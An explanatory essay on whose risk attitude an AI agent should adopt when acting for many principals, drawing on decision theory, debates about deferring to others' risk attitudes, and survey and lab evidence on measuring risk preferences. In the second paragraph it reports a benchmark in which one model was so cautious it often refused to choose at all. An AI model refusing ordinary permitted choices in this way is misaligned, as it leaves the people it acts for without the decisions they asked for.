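# Whose risk attitude an AI should adopt when acting for many people

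## What a risk attitude is and why acting for others raises a question about it

A risk attitude is how someone trades a higher average result against the spread of possible results. Some people accept a much lower average to rule out a bad outcome, while others accept a lower average for a small chance of a very good one. People who choose for themselves live with the results of their own gambles, but when a doctor, a trustee or a health ministry chooses, someone else does. The same is true of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as booking, writing to people or investing money with little supervision. The person an agent acts for is its principal. An agent may have one principal or millions, and they may disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

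AI agents already have risk attitudes, whether or not anyone chose them with the principal in mind. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave language models a long series of choices between safe and risky options. The newer models mostly picked the option with the higher average payoff. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than its contemporaries, and Opus 5.5 was even more cautious, often so much that it refused to choose. Two people who give the same task to two current models may therefore get quite different levels of caution that neither requested.

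### Prospects and certainty equivalents

A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and the probability of each. "£300 if a coin lands heads, otherwise nothing" is a prospect, and so is £100 for certain, which has only one outcome. The coin flip is worth £150 on average. Someone who ranks prospects by their average alone is risk-neutral and takes the flip. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) uses this pair to illustrate the more common reaction, risk aversion. A risk-averse person may take the £100, giving up £50 of average winnings to avoid ending up with nothing. In general, a risk-averse chooser prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and a risk-seeking chooser prefers the gamble.

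A person's risk attitude can be measured using the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount they find exactly as good as a given gamble. For a risk-neutral person, the certainty equivalent of the coin flip is £150. If it is £90 for someone else, the £60 difference measures that person's aversion to the risk. Experimenters find the certainty equivalent by offering a series of sure amounts against the same gamble and noting where the subject switches between the gamble and the sure amount. Mikaelson and colleagues used the same method on their models.

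### Risk in money and risk in welfare

It always matters what the risk is in. The orthodox account of risky choice is expected utility theory, on which a chooser attaches a number, a utility, to each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Expected utility theory explains risk aversion about money by supposing that each extra pound adds less to a person's utility than the one before. If the first £100 does more for someone than the next £200, then £100 for certain can have a higher expected utility than an even chance of £300 or nothing.

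That explanation does not fit everybody. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, and Bob, who would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first. Offered $50 or a coin flip between $100 and nothing, both take the $50. Alice does so because the extra money is worth little to her, while Bob does so because he would rather have something guaranteed than risk getting nothing. Alice is risk-averse in money but may be neutral about risks to her welfare, meaning how well her life goes. If Bob's welfare here depends only on how much he enjoys the money, he is risk-averse in welfare itself.

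People can show the same attitude when they choose for the benefit of others. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, the philosopher Michael Zhao imagines a contestant playing a quiz for a charity that buys mosquito nets at $5 each. The contestant has won $50,000 and can keep it or stake it on a question worth $1 million, with a 10% chance of answering correctly. Playing on is worth $100,000 on average. Many people would still think it all right to walk away. Their reason cannot be the diminishing value of money, because in this case every net does as much good as the last.

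Expected utility theory can still represent Bob, but his utility then no longer measures his welfare. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences between prospects satisfy four axioms behaves as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. The function is constructed from the person's choices, and nothing in the proof makes it a measure of how good the outcomes are. So Bob's utility function can flatten while his welfare rises in a straight line. Dietrich (2025) concludes that utility combines welfare with attitude to risk in welfare, and proposes a separate measure of welfare. Treating utility and welfare as the same quantity is called Bernoulli's hypothesis. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, points out that under this hypothesis everyone counts as maximising expected welfare, and so as risk-neutral about welfare.

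The shape of the utility curve also can't explain all risk aversion. Buchak relies on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a person would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich or poor they were. If a flattening utility curve is the whole explanation, that person must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large, which almost nobody would do.

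A second difficulty goes back to the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most people also prefer $1 million for certain to a prospect with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If we write each preference in expected utilities and cancel what its two options share, the first requires 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) to be greater than 0.11u($1m), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utilities for the three sums can satisfy both, so something else seems to influence ordinary choices. Buchak takes this to be a concern with the gamble as a whole, in particular with how bad its worst outcome is.

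### A choice between two treatments

A medical example from Thoma (2022), *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, isolates the role of risk attitude. A patient with a life-threatening condition must choose between two treatments. Neither affects the patient's quality of life, and the patient values every remaining year equally. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten the patient's life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise does not shorten it.

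The average loss under Treatment 2 is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years, against 2 years under Treatment 1, so a patient who is risk-neutral in life-years chooses Treatment 2. Many people would rather lose the 2 years than take a 10% chance of losing 18. Since each year counts the same to them, the reason can't be that later years matter less.

Buchak's formula for risk-weighted expected utility gives such patients a consistent rule. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, scaled by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. With the outcomes ordered from worst (u₁) to best (uₙ), and Pₖ standing for the probability of an outcome at least as good as the k-th,

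REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The chooser's risk function, r, never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. A chooser with r(p) = p² gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability. If their utility is linear in money, they value a coin flip between $0 and $100 at 0 + 0.25 × 100 = $25, half its average payout.

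If each lost year counts as −1, the worst outcome of Treatment 2 is −18, and there is a 90% chance of losing no years, which is 18 better. The risk-neutral patient scores the treatment at −18 + 0.9 × 18 = −1.8, which is better than the sure loss of −2. A patient with r(p) = p² scores it at −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42, and so takes the sure loss. This score is also the certainty equivalent, meaning that the patient would accept a sure loss of up to 3.42 years to avoid the gamble.

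Much less risk aversion than this is enough to favor Treatment 1. It comes out ahead as soon as r(0.9) falls below 16/18, or about 0.89, so treating a 90% chance of escaping unharmed as if it were 88% is enough. When the averages are this close, a slight difference in risk attitude decides which treatment to choose.

### Whether rationality already settles it

The two patients agree on how bad each outcome is and how likely it is, but they choose differently. If both are rational, values and probabilities alone do not determine what a rational person chooses. Buchak holds that the choice also depends on how a person decides to pursue what they want, whether by making sure of something decent or by keeping open the chance of something much better. She sees no more reason for rationality to require one answer here than for it to require people to want particular things. *Taking Risks on Behalf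 of Another* reports that a growing number of decision theorists hold similar views, though they disagree about which formal theory best expresses them.

The opposing view is that rationality requires risk neutrality about value. This follows from expected utility theory if utility is just a measure of how good outcomes are, as many moral philosophers take it to be. On this reading, someone who values every year of life equally makes a mistake by choosing Treatment 1. The same assumption is built into much of AI engineering. Thoma observes in her work on artificial agents that designers ordinarily specify an objective and then program or train the agent to maximise its expected value, and that an agent that did this perfectly would be risk-neutral about that objective.

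The axioms of expected utility theory do not by themselves establish the opposing view. Bob's choice of the sure $50 is compatible with all of them, so a defender has to add the premise that utility measures value, which the other side rejects. Zhao thinks people should maximise expected value in moral decisions, but concedes that the usual arguments fail to rule out risk-averse alternatives. He imagines ten hikers trapped by an avalanche. One rescue plan has an even chance of saving all ten, and another is sure to save four. Many people prefer the second plan, and Zhao does not call them irrational. He argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want the option with the higher average chosen every time in a long series of decisions, and that each single choice should match what they would want for the series. If this argument succeeds, it shows that risk-averse people should usually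 act as though they were risk-neutral, but not that their attitude is irrational.

### Choosing for someone else

Suppose the patient is unconscious and a relative has to decide. The relative values the years as the patient does and accepts the same odds, but would gamble, knowing that the patient would take the sure loss. The only thing left to settle is which risk attitude the relative should use, and *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* distinguishes three answers.

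On the deferential view, the relative should use the patient's risk attitude, or the best available guess at it, and choose Treatment 1. On the required view, the relative must use one fixed attitude for choices made on behalf of others, regardless of how the patient or the relative feels about risk. If that attitude is risk neutrality, the relative must choose Treatment 2. If it is a cautious attitude, such as the most risk-averse one that is still reasonable, the relative must choose Treatment 1, even for a patient who would have gambled. On the permissive view, the relative may use any reasonable attitude, including their own, so either treatment is acceptable.

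For people who think only one risk attitude is rational, the permissive view is the same as the required one, but they still have to say whether to defer to a patient with a different attitude. There are also mixed positions, such as Buchak's view that the relative should defer when the patient's attitude is known and otherwise err on the side of caution. The case for deference depends a good deal on whether a risk attitude is part of what a person values or only a way of pursuing it.

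Developers of AI agents face much the same choice. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who both think a new restaurant is more than twice as good as an old one. They agree that the chance of getting a table at the new restaurant is about 50%, while the old one takes reservations. Nate tries the new restaurant, and Kate books a table at the old one. If Kate's risk function is r(p) = p² and a failed evening counts as zero, she would try the new restaurant only if she thought it was more than four times as good. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would not know which restaurant to choose for either of them.

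Clatterbuck and colleagues propose two models of what such an assistant is. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's risk attitude, so this model fits the deferential view. An off-the-shelf tool is a means of getting good results, and its developers fix its attitude or keep it within narrow limits, which fits the required or the permissive view. Users of tools keep some control by choosing from a range, as savers choose between a conservative fund and an aggressive one. An assistant could also fall between the two models. It might follow its user's attitude except where that attitude is reckless, or start out neutral and adjust a little as it learns. Thoma raises the prior question of whom an artificial agent stands in for, which could be its individual users or the designers and regulators who control many such agents at once.

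### When there are many principals

Choices that affect several people require a few more terms. Judging a prospect ex ante means judging it before anyone knows how the risk will turn out, and judging it ex post means looking at the results afterwards. Ex ante Pareto is the principle that if everyone affected prefers one prospect to another, society should prefer it too. Statewise dominance is the principle that an option is better if its outcome is better in every possible state of the world.

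A deferential agent with a single principal knows whose risk attitude it is meant to follow. With many principals there may be no common attitude, and somebody has to decide how to combine the different ones. Dietrich proposes that society adopt the average. But a difficulty remains even when everyone has the same attitude, because the agent must also decide what to combine first. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) shows this with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the risk function r(p) = p². Under the status quo, each has 5 units of welfare for certain. The alternative is a fair coin flip that gives the winner 11 units and the loser none. Afryea wins on heads and Beom-seok on tails.

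One procedure first adds up welfare across people within each outcome, then applies the risk attitude to the totals. The status quo yields a total of 10, and the coin flip yields 11 whichever way the coin lands. Since the total carries no risk, the shared caution does not affect the choice, and the agent flips the coin.

In the other procedure, the agent first works out what each prospect is worth to each person, then adds up those values. The status quo is worth 5 each to Afryea and Beom-seok, or 10 in total. The coin flip is worth 0 + 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each, or 5.5 in total, so the agent leaves things as they are.

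Both people prefer the status quo, so ex ante Pareto favours it. But if more total welfare makes for a better outcome, statewise dominance favours the coin flip, so an agent that ranks outcomes this way cannot satisfy both principles. One could avoid the conflict in this example by ranking 5 each above 11 for one person and nothing for the other, since the status quo would then have the better outcome however the coin lands. That would replace the ranking by total welfare with one that counts how evenly welfare is spread.

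## How much people's risk attitudes differ and how well they can be measured

An agent can copy its principals' risk attitudes only if it can find out what they are. If people's attitudes don't differ much, finding out isn't worth the effort, because one setting would suit nearly everyone.

### Differences within and between countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compares about 80,000 people in 76 countries with around 90% of the world's population. It uses the Global Preference Survey, which the polling company Gallup ran in 2012 with representative samples, typically of 1,000 people per country.

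Interviewers asked about risk in two ways. First, people imagined choosing between a sure payment and an even chance of a larger sum or nothing. The next sure payment was higher if they chose the gamble and lower if they chose the payment. Five such choices gave an estimate of each person's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they valued as much as the gamble. Second, people answered the question "In general, how willing are you to take risks?" on an 11-point scale. Falk and colleagues gave the two measures roughly equal weight because that mix had best predicted choices for real money in an earlier experiment.

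Differences between countries account for only 9% of the variation in the resulting scores. Some of the other 91% is measurement error, which makes people in the same country look more varied than they are. Falk and colleagues note that when people answer single questions of this kind twice, their answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Correcting for that much error raises the countries' share to 15–18%, so most of the variation is still among people in the same country.

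Personal characteristics help a little more in predicting risk attitudes. Older people are less willing to take risks than younger people, and women less than men. People who rate themselves as good at maths are more willing, and those at the two ends of the 11-point maths scale differ by almost half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. But country, age, sex and maths rating together explain only 17% of the variation, so a developer who knew all four facts about a user still could not predict that user's attitude well.

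The survey's gambles were imaginary. In *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) paid real money to 2,939 students in 30 countries, adjusting the sums for local prices. Each student made choices about 28 prospects, and one randomly drawn choice determined the payment. Here too, individuals differed more than countries did, and personal characteristics explained little. Students in poorer countries took more risk on average, which is surprising because richer people usually take more risk than poorer people within a country.

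These experiments also show why one number may not describe a person's attitude. l'Haridon and Vieider treated utility as linear in money over these modest sums and estimated how much weight, w(p), people give to a probability p of winning:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

For gains, w plays the same role as Buchak's risk function r. A lower α makes people less sensitive to changes in intermediate probabilities, and a higher β makes them more pessimistic. The worldwide estimates for gains are α = 0.602 and β = 0.908, which give a 10% chance of winning a weight of 0.22 and a 90% chance a weight of 0.79. The typical student therefore values a 10% chance of €20 at about €4.50, compared with an average payoff of €2, and a 90% chance at about €15.80, compared with an average of €18. This student is risk-seeking when a gain is unlikely and risk-averse when it is nearly certain, so an agent that assumed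 a single level of caution would misjudge one of the two cases.

### The difference between men and women

Researchers have long disagreed about how much men and women differ in risk aversion. In the Global Preference Survey, women are more risk-averse than men in 95% of countries, and the gap is a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. Falk and colleagues cite a review in which roughly 40% of earlier studies found no difference, perhaps because many of them were small.

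The data from l'Haridon and Vieider suggest that the disagreement also arises because the gap between men and women depends on the odds. Women in their experiments were only slightly more pessimistic than men about gains, but clearly less sensitive to changes in probability. For American students of average age and height, the estimates imply that a man weights a 90% chance of winning at 0.83 and a woman at 0.79. At a 10% chance the order reverses, with the man at 0.14 and the woman at 0.15. An experiment focused on likely gains would therefore find women more cautious, while one focused on unlikely gains might find no difference.

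Even in the survey, where the gap between women and men is consistent, sex is a weak predictor of any one person's risk attitude. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman is more cautious than a randomly chosen man only about 55% of the time.

Students with higher maths marks responded more strongly to differences in probability and made fewer erratic choices, but they were no less pessimistic. Some of the apparent caution of people who are weaker at maths may be confusion about the question, which an agent has no reason to copy.

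### How a price list works

The standard laboratory tool is the multiple price list, a menu of paired lotteries that a person works through from top to bottom. The best-known version comes from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave it to students in Innsbruck with the payoffs multiplied by five, so the safe lottery paid €10 or €8 and the risky one paid €19.25 or €0.50. Both lotteries in a row offer the same chance of their higher prize, and that chance rises by ten percentage points with each row.

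| Row | Chance of higher prize | Average, safe | Average, risky | γ if the person switches to risky here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | €8.20 | €2.38 | below −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | €8.40 | €4.25 | −1.71 to −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | €8.60 | €6.13 | −0.95 to −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | €8.80 | €8.00 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | €9.00 | €9.88 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | €9.20 | €11.75 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | €9.40 | €13.63 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
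| 8 | 80% | €9.60 | €15.50 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% | €9.80 | €17.38 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | €10.00 | €19.25 | above 1.37 |

Someone who is risk-neutral in money switches at row 5, the first row where the risky lottery has the higher average payoff. A risk-averse person switches later. Row 10 involves no risk, so anyone who still picks the safe lottery there has probably misunderstood the task.

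To turn the switching row into a number, experimenters usually assume expected utility with u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ = 0 is risk neutrality and higher values mean more aversion. Take a person who switches at row 7. In row 6 they preferred the safe lottery, so their γ must be higher than the value that makes the two lotteries there equally good:

0.6 × 19.25^(1−γ) + 0.4 × 0.5^(1−γ) = 0.6 × 10^(1−γ) + 0.4 × 8^(1−γ)

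Solving the equation gives a γ of about 0.41. Using row 7's probabilities instead gives about 0.68, so the person's γ lies between the two. Such a person would value a coin flip between €20 and €100, worth €60 on average, at between €50 and €54.

That calculation depends on the assumption about utility. Suppose instead that the person's utility is linear in money and they follow Buchak's formula with r(p) = p². The safe lottery is then worth 8 + 2p² and the risky one 0.5 + 18.75p², so the risky one is worth more once p² exceeds 0.448, which first happens at 70%, again row 7. A single price list therefore can't distinguish someone for whom extra money matters less and less from someone who dislikes risk as such, like Alice and Bob in Buchak's example. The two could want different things from an agent handling their health rather than their money.

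People also make mistakes. Some switch back and forth between the columns, which no value of γ can explain. Holzmeister and Stefan allowed only one switch, as experimenters often do, which yields a clean estimate of γ even for people who were confused.

### How well different measures agree

Besides the price list, the 198 students in Innsbruck completed three other common tasks, all with real payoffs. Holzmeister and Stefan worked out the range of γ that each choice implied and checked whether each person's ranges were compatible. The ranges were compatible in fewer than half of the comparisons between two tasks, and the spread resembled what random choices would have produced.

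Earlier work found similar results. Pedroni and colleagues (2017), whose results Holzmeister and Stefan summarise, compared six methods and found large disagreements even after allowing for measurement error and numeracy. *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking* cites a six-method comparison in which 88% of people switched between risk-averse and risk-seeking at least once. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because someone with an 80% chance of appearing risk-averse on each of six independent tests would switch at least once about 74% of the time.

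In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk preference to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Stated measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, behavioural measures had them play games or choose lotteries, usually for money, and frequency measures asked how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The average correlation between stated and behavioural measures was only 0.06. It was also low among the behavioural measures, at 0.08, and higher among the stated measures, at 0.20.

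Six months later, 109 of these people repeated all the measures. Their earlier and later scores correlated at 0.68 on average for stated measures and 0.46 for behavioural ones. Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor, a score for whatever the measures had in common, and its correlation over the six months was 0.85. This factor reflected the stated measures and the reports of risky habits, but hardly reflected the behavioural tasks.

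The newest and largest analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports worse results for behavioural tasks. It pooled 358 measures from 579,114 people and estimated reliability, the share of the variation between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for stated measures and 0.25 for behavioural ones. The average correlation between any two measures was 0.17. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* cites benchmarks of 0.8 for agreement between repeated tests and 0.5 for agreement between measures of the same thing.

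The measures seem to disagree because they measure different things, not just because of random error. The usual correction for random error divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With the averages from Frey and colleagues, this raises the correlation from 0.06 to 0.06/√(0.68 × 0.46), or about 0.11, which is still very low. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed.

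It is less clear what those things are. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer general questions by recalling how they have behaved in life, which changes slowly, whereas in an unfamiliar game they have to work out a response on the spot. Holzmeister and Stefan asked their students to rate how risky each of their choices was, and the ratings tracked the estimates from the tasks. The students apparently knew that they were taking more risk in one task than in another. If so, they may want different levels of risk in different settings, and it would be a mistake for an agent to remove the differences.

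### Real stakes and observed behaviour

Asking users about imaginary gambles would be cheapest for developers, but the answers may not match how people choose when large sums are real. Holt and Laury found that multiplying imaginary payoffs by 20, 50 or 90 made no significant difference to people's choices, but that people became much more risk-averse when the larger sums were real. In most sessions, people faced the large real payoffs only after making choices with small real ones and large imaginary ones, so the order of the tasks might explain part of the rise. Holt and Laury later ran new sessions to separate the effect of order from that of payoff size. Other experimenters have found no difference between real and imaginary payoffs. If people do become more risk-averse as real stakes grow, this also undermines the price-list calculation, because its formula gives each person the same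 γ whatever the stakes.

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones, and they consider direct observation as another source of data. An agent that observes its user would at least see decisions with real consequences. But behaviour depends on opportunity as well as risk attitude. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that owning a car gives a person more chances to drive dangerously. Similarly, a user who never buys shares may be cautious or may have no savings.

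According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, people choosing between a safe and a risky option also decide differently depending on whether they read the probabilities or learn them by sampling outcomes. The average gap is 18.7 percentage points. A user's answers to written questions may therefore poorly predict what they would do after months of experience with an investment or a commuter train.

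### How far to pull an estimate toward the average

When a measurement is noisy, an extreme score is more likely than a moderate one to owe something to chance. The standard remedy is to move each person's score toward the population average, using the reliability ρ:

estimate = average + ρ × (score − average)

If measurement errors are unrelated to people's true attitudes, the linear rule with the smallest average squared error moves each person's score a fraction 1 − ρ of the way to the population average, where ρ is the measure's reliability. A score from a stated measure with ρ = 0.61 should therefore move 39% of the way, and a score from a behavioural task with ρ = 0.25 should move 75%. For example, if the population's average certainty equivalent for a coin flip between €100 and nothing is €40, and a user's is €20 on a single behavioural task, the best estimate for that user is 40 +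 0.25 × (20 − 40) = €35. This is much closer to the population average than to the user's measured value.

More measurements reduce the pull. The average of n tasks with independent errors, each with reliability ρ, has reliability nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Four tasks raise reliability from 0.25 to 0.57 and lower the estimate to about €29. Reaching the benchmark of 0.8 takes twelve tasks, which lower the estimate to €24. Few users would complete twelve sets of lotteries before letting an assistant book a flight.

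Repeating a measurement, however, removes only random error. If an agent uses a questionnaire to predict what its user would do in an actual gamble, the correlation between the two measures takes the place of ρ, with both scores in standard deviations. Frey and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06, so an agent should treat a user who scores two standard deviations above average on the questionnaire as only 0.12 standard deviations above average in the gamble. This moves the estimate 94% of the way back to the average, so the questionnaire is hardly worth the user's time. When the stakes are high, it makes more sense to ask about the decision itself.

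The agent could also start from a narrower average, such as that of the user's country or age group. This helps a little, but the differences between groups are small compared with those between individuals. Using averages by sex, for example, would give women more cautious agents even though a person's sex barely helps predict their risk attitude.

Pulling estimates strongly toward the average keeps errors small across the population as a whole, but makes them larger for the people furthest from the average. If the user in the example really values the coin flip at €20, an agent that assumes €35 will take gambles on their behalf that they would have refused.

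Average risk attitudes are much easier to measure than individual ones, because random errors largely cancel out across people. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on a population's average score is about ±0.06 standard deviations, even if each individual score is unreliable. An agent that applies one attitude for a whole population could estimate the average quite precisely with any one method. It would still have to choose the method, because surveying more people would not resolve differences between answers about imaginary money and choices about real money.

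## Deferring to another person's risk attitude: the arguments and the medical standards

Measuring someone's risk attitude accurately does not by itself give anyone else a reason to act on it. Suppose a relative must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, and knows that the patient would give up 2 years of life for certain to avoid a 10% chance of losing 18. Buchak thinks we all recognise a duty to choose as the patient would. Bovens, in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, finds it perfectly acceptable for the relative to add some extra caution. Because these intuitions conflict, the case for deference has to rest on arguments.

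### The patient's interests and the patient's autonomy

One argument is that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are good for them. The certain loss would then be in a cautious patient's interest and the gamble in a risk-neutral patient's, even if both valued every year equally. A relative who wants what is good for the patient would therefore need to know the patient's risk attitude. Thoma explains in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that people reach this position from two views of welfare. Some think that getting what you want is what makes your life go well, while others think only that your wants are the best evidence of what is good for you.

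The other argument appeals to autonomy, a person's control over their own life. Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, imagines someone who has to break down a neighbour's front door to save a third person from choking. They could kick it down or use explosives, which is easier but might burn down the whole house. If a fire is unlikely enough, the neighbour's expected loss is the same either way. The neighbour may still mind the risk of losing the house far more than the certain loss of the door, and a rescuer who treats the two options as equivalent ignores that. Jonker thinks risk attitudes deserve the same respect as value judgements, because people use both to decide what sort of life to lead. People can hand decisions to a professional adviser and keep their autonomy, provided the adviser responds to what they care about.

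Mogensen adds that imposing your own risk attitude on someone is in one way harder to defend than ordinary paternalism. If you accept that the other person's attitude is as reasonable as your own, you can't claim to know better, as a paternalist who overrides a confused patient can.

The autonomy argument is strongest for a proxy, who makes a decision the patient would normally make and may have the patient's instructions. A health ministry that decides which drugs to fund is not a proxy, because no patient could have made that decision. If the ministry should defer to citizens' risk attitudes, the reason may be that a liberal state ought to stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, including cautious and daring ones.

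### Values and ways of pursuing them

Both arguments are best known as arguments for respecting what people want. Thoma asks whether they also apply to how much risk people take to get it. Suppose the relative chooses the gamble for the cautious patient, and the patient loses no years of life. If the patient cared only about years of life, and was cautious only as a way of pursuing them, they got everything they wanted. But if they also valued security for its own sake, the relative deprived them of that security even though the gamble turned out well.

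Decision theorists disagree about what a risk attitude is. H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley treat risk attitudes as desires about chances, which differ from other desires only in what they are about. On this view, the case for deferring to a person's risk attitude is as strong as the case for deferring to anything else they value. Buchak instead treats a risk attitude as a way of pursuing goals, all of which are represented in the utility function.

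If Buchak is right about this, the argument from interests fails, because a relative who gambles within reasonable limits is still pursuing what is good for the patient. Buchak and the philosopher Jacob Nebel have defended something close to this conclusion. They hold that when reasonable risk attitudes lead to different rankings of two gambles, there is no fact about which gamble is better for a person, whatever that person's own attitude.

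The autonomy argument might survive, but only if it matters morally how people pursue their goals. Thoma gives the example of a shopper who always picks the left-hand of two identical lettuces. Handing this shopper the right-hand one would not wrong them. Caution may well matter more than this habit, perhaps because it is part of someone's character or because they have resolved to live by it. Even then, it does not follow that others should be cautious on their behalf, since a cautious person might prefer a more daring agent.

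Developers could ask users how much risk they want an agent to take for them, since how users gamble with their own money does not show this. If a user tells the agent to "be bolder than I would be", respect for autonomy gives it a reason to comply.

### Buchak's rule and the default of caution

Buchak defends deference even though she treats risk attitudes as methods. Under her rule, someone who chooses for another person should use that person's risk attitude if they know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.

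Buchak gives the example of an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be caused by a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave a spasm moderately painful and a pulled muscle mildly painful. People may choose either treatment for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should give the acquaintance ice.

Buchak suggests that reasonable caution gives the worse half of the possibilities at most about five times as much weight as the better half. Suppose heat is equally likely to bring intense pain (scored 0) or relief (12), and ice is equally likely to bring moderate pain (4) or mild pain (6). Heat is better on average, by 6 to 5. At Buchak's limit, however, r(0.5) = 1/6, so heat is worth 12/6 = 2 and ice is worth 4 + 2/6 ≈ 4.33. Relief would have to score more than 26 before the rule allowed heat.

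This much caution can mean accepting a much larger average loss. If the risk function has the form r(p) = pᵏ, Buchak's limit makes k about 2.6 and r(0.9) about 0.76. The risky treatment then scores −18 + 0.76 × 18, or about −4.3. A relative who knew nothing about the patient's attitude would have to accept a guaranteed loss of up to 4.3 years to avoid a gamble that loses 1.8 years on average.

Buchak's main defence of the default is that nobody could reasonably complain about it. If the acquaintance gets heat and turns out to have a pulled muscle, "it might have been a spasm" sounds like an irresponsible excuse, whereas "heat might have caused you intense pain" is a good answer to someone who got ice for a spasm. But the person with the spasm has missed out on relief and may feel that the helper was too timid. Buchak admits that decision theory gives no reason to discount this complaint,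 and appeals to ordinary practice instead. A carpool driver who discovers broken seatbelts needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix them and arrive late. This example is weak support for the default, because an injury is so much worse than a delay that a risk-neutral driver would probably fix the seatbelts too.

Another possible defence treats the patient's possible futures as different people and gives the worst-off the strongest claim. Thoma objects that this would justify caution even when the patient's attitude is known, which would undermine the other half of the rule. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) again argued that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people, and she used this connection to derive a schema for both known and unknown attitudes.

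Buchak also uses the default in political philosophy to argue for giving priority to the worse off. The argument is based on what people would choose for society if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Weithman (2025) rejects the equal-chance assumption in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*. In *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance*, Nebel argues that Buchak's approach leads to choices that everyone affected would reject.

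How often an AI agent can defer to a person's risk attitude depends largely on what counts as knowing it. The best statistical guess about a stranger's attitude is close to the population average, but Buchak does not think a majority's willingness to take a risk justifies imposing it on someone who might belong to a sizeable minority that would refuse. Buchak does allow that facts about a person's group could sometimes amount to knowledge of their preferences. Individual measurements are so unreliable that a strict standard of knowledge would leave an agent using the cautious default for nearly all its users, most of whom are less cautious than the default.

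### Reasons to be more cautious or more daring than the person

Bovens defends extra caution even when the person's own attitude is known. He cites a study by the economists Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi, which found that unscheduled caesarean sections were more common among mothers who were not doctors than among mothers who were. When a birth runs into difficulty, a caesarean is often the less risky option, with a result between that of a successful vaginal birth and that of a failed one. Bovens suggests that obstetricians carry out the decisions of mothers who are doctors but decide for the others, and cannot accept a death or injury for which they would be responsible. He concedes that the gap disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary, which points to money as the explanation, but the moral claim that deciding for someone else justifies extra caution could still be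 right.

Bovens also considers parents choosing between town and country for a child who has an even chance of being disabled. A disabled child's welfare would be 0.1 in town and 0 in the country, and a healthy child's would be 0.8 in town and 1 in the country. Expected welfare is higher in the country (0.5) than in town (0.45), but a risk-weighted formula favours town if r(0.5) is below one third. Bovens thinks the parents may choose town even if a rational, well-informed child would choose the country. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve disagree, and hold that parents of a single child should maximise the child's expected welfare.

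Thoma replies to Bovens that an obstetrician who is avoiding their own distress is no longer choosing purely for the mother. Thoma adds that if the distress instead shows that the obstetrician may choose the risk attitude, it is unclear why they may be more cautious than the mother but not less.

Hecht argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it is sometimes permissible to take a riskier option for someone else even when it does not maximise their expected utility. Hecht looks for a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turned out, and thinks this is easier to find when every option is bad. As Thoma reports the argument, the justification depends on whether the gamble offers a chance of a minimally decent life. If every safe option would leave a person below that level, they could reasonably complain about caution. Buchak's default rests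 on the assumption that nobody could have such a complaint.

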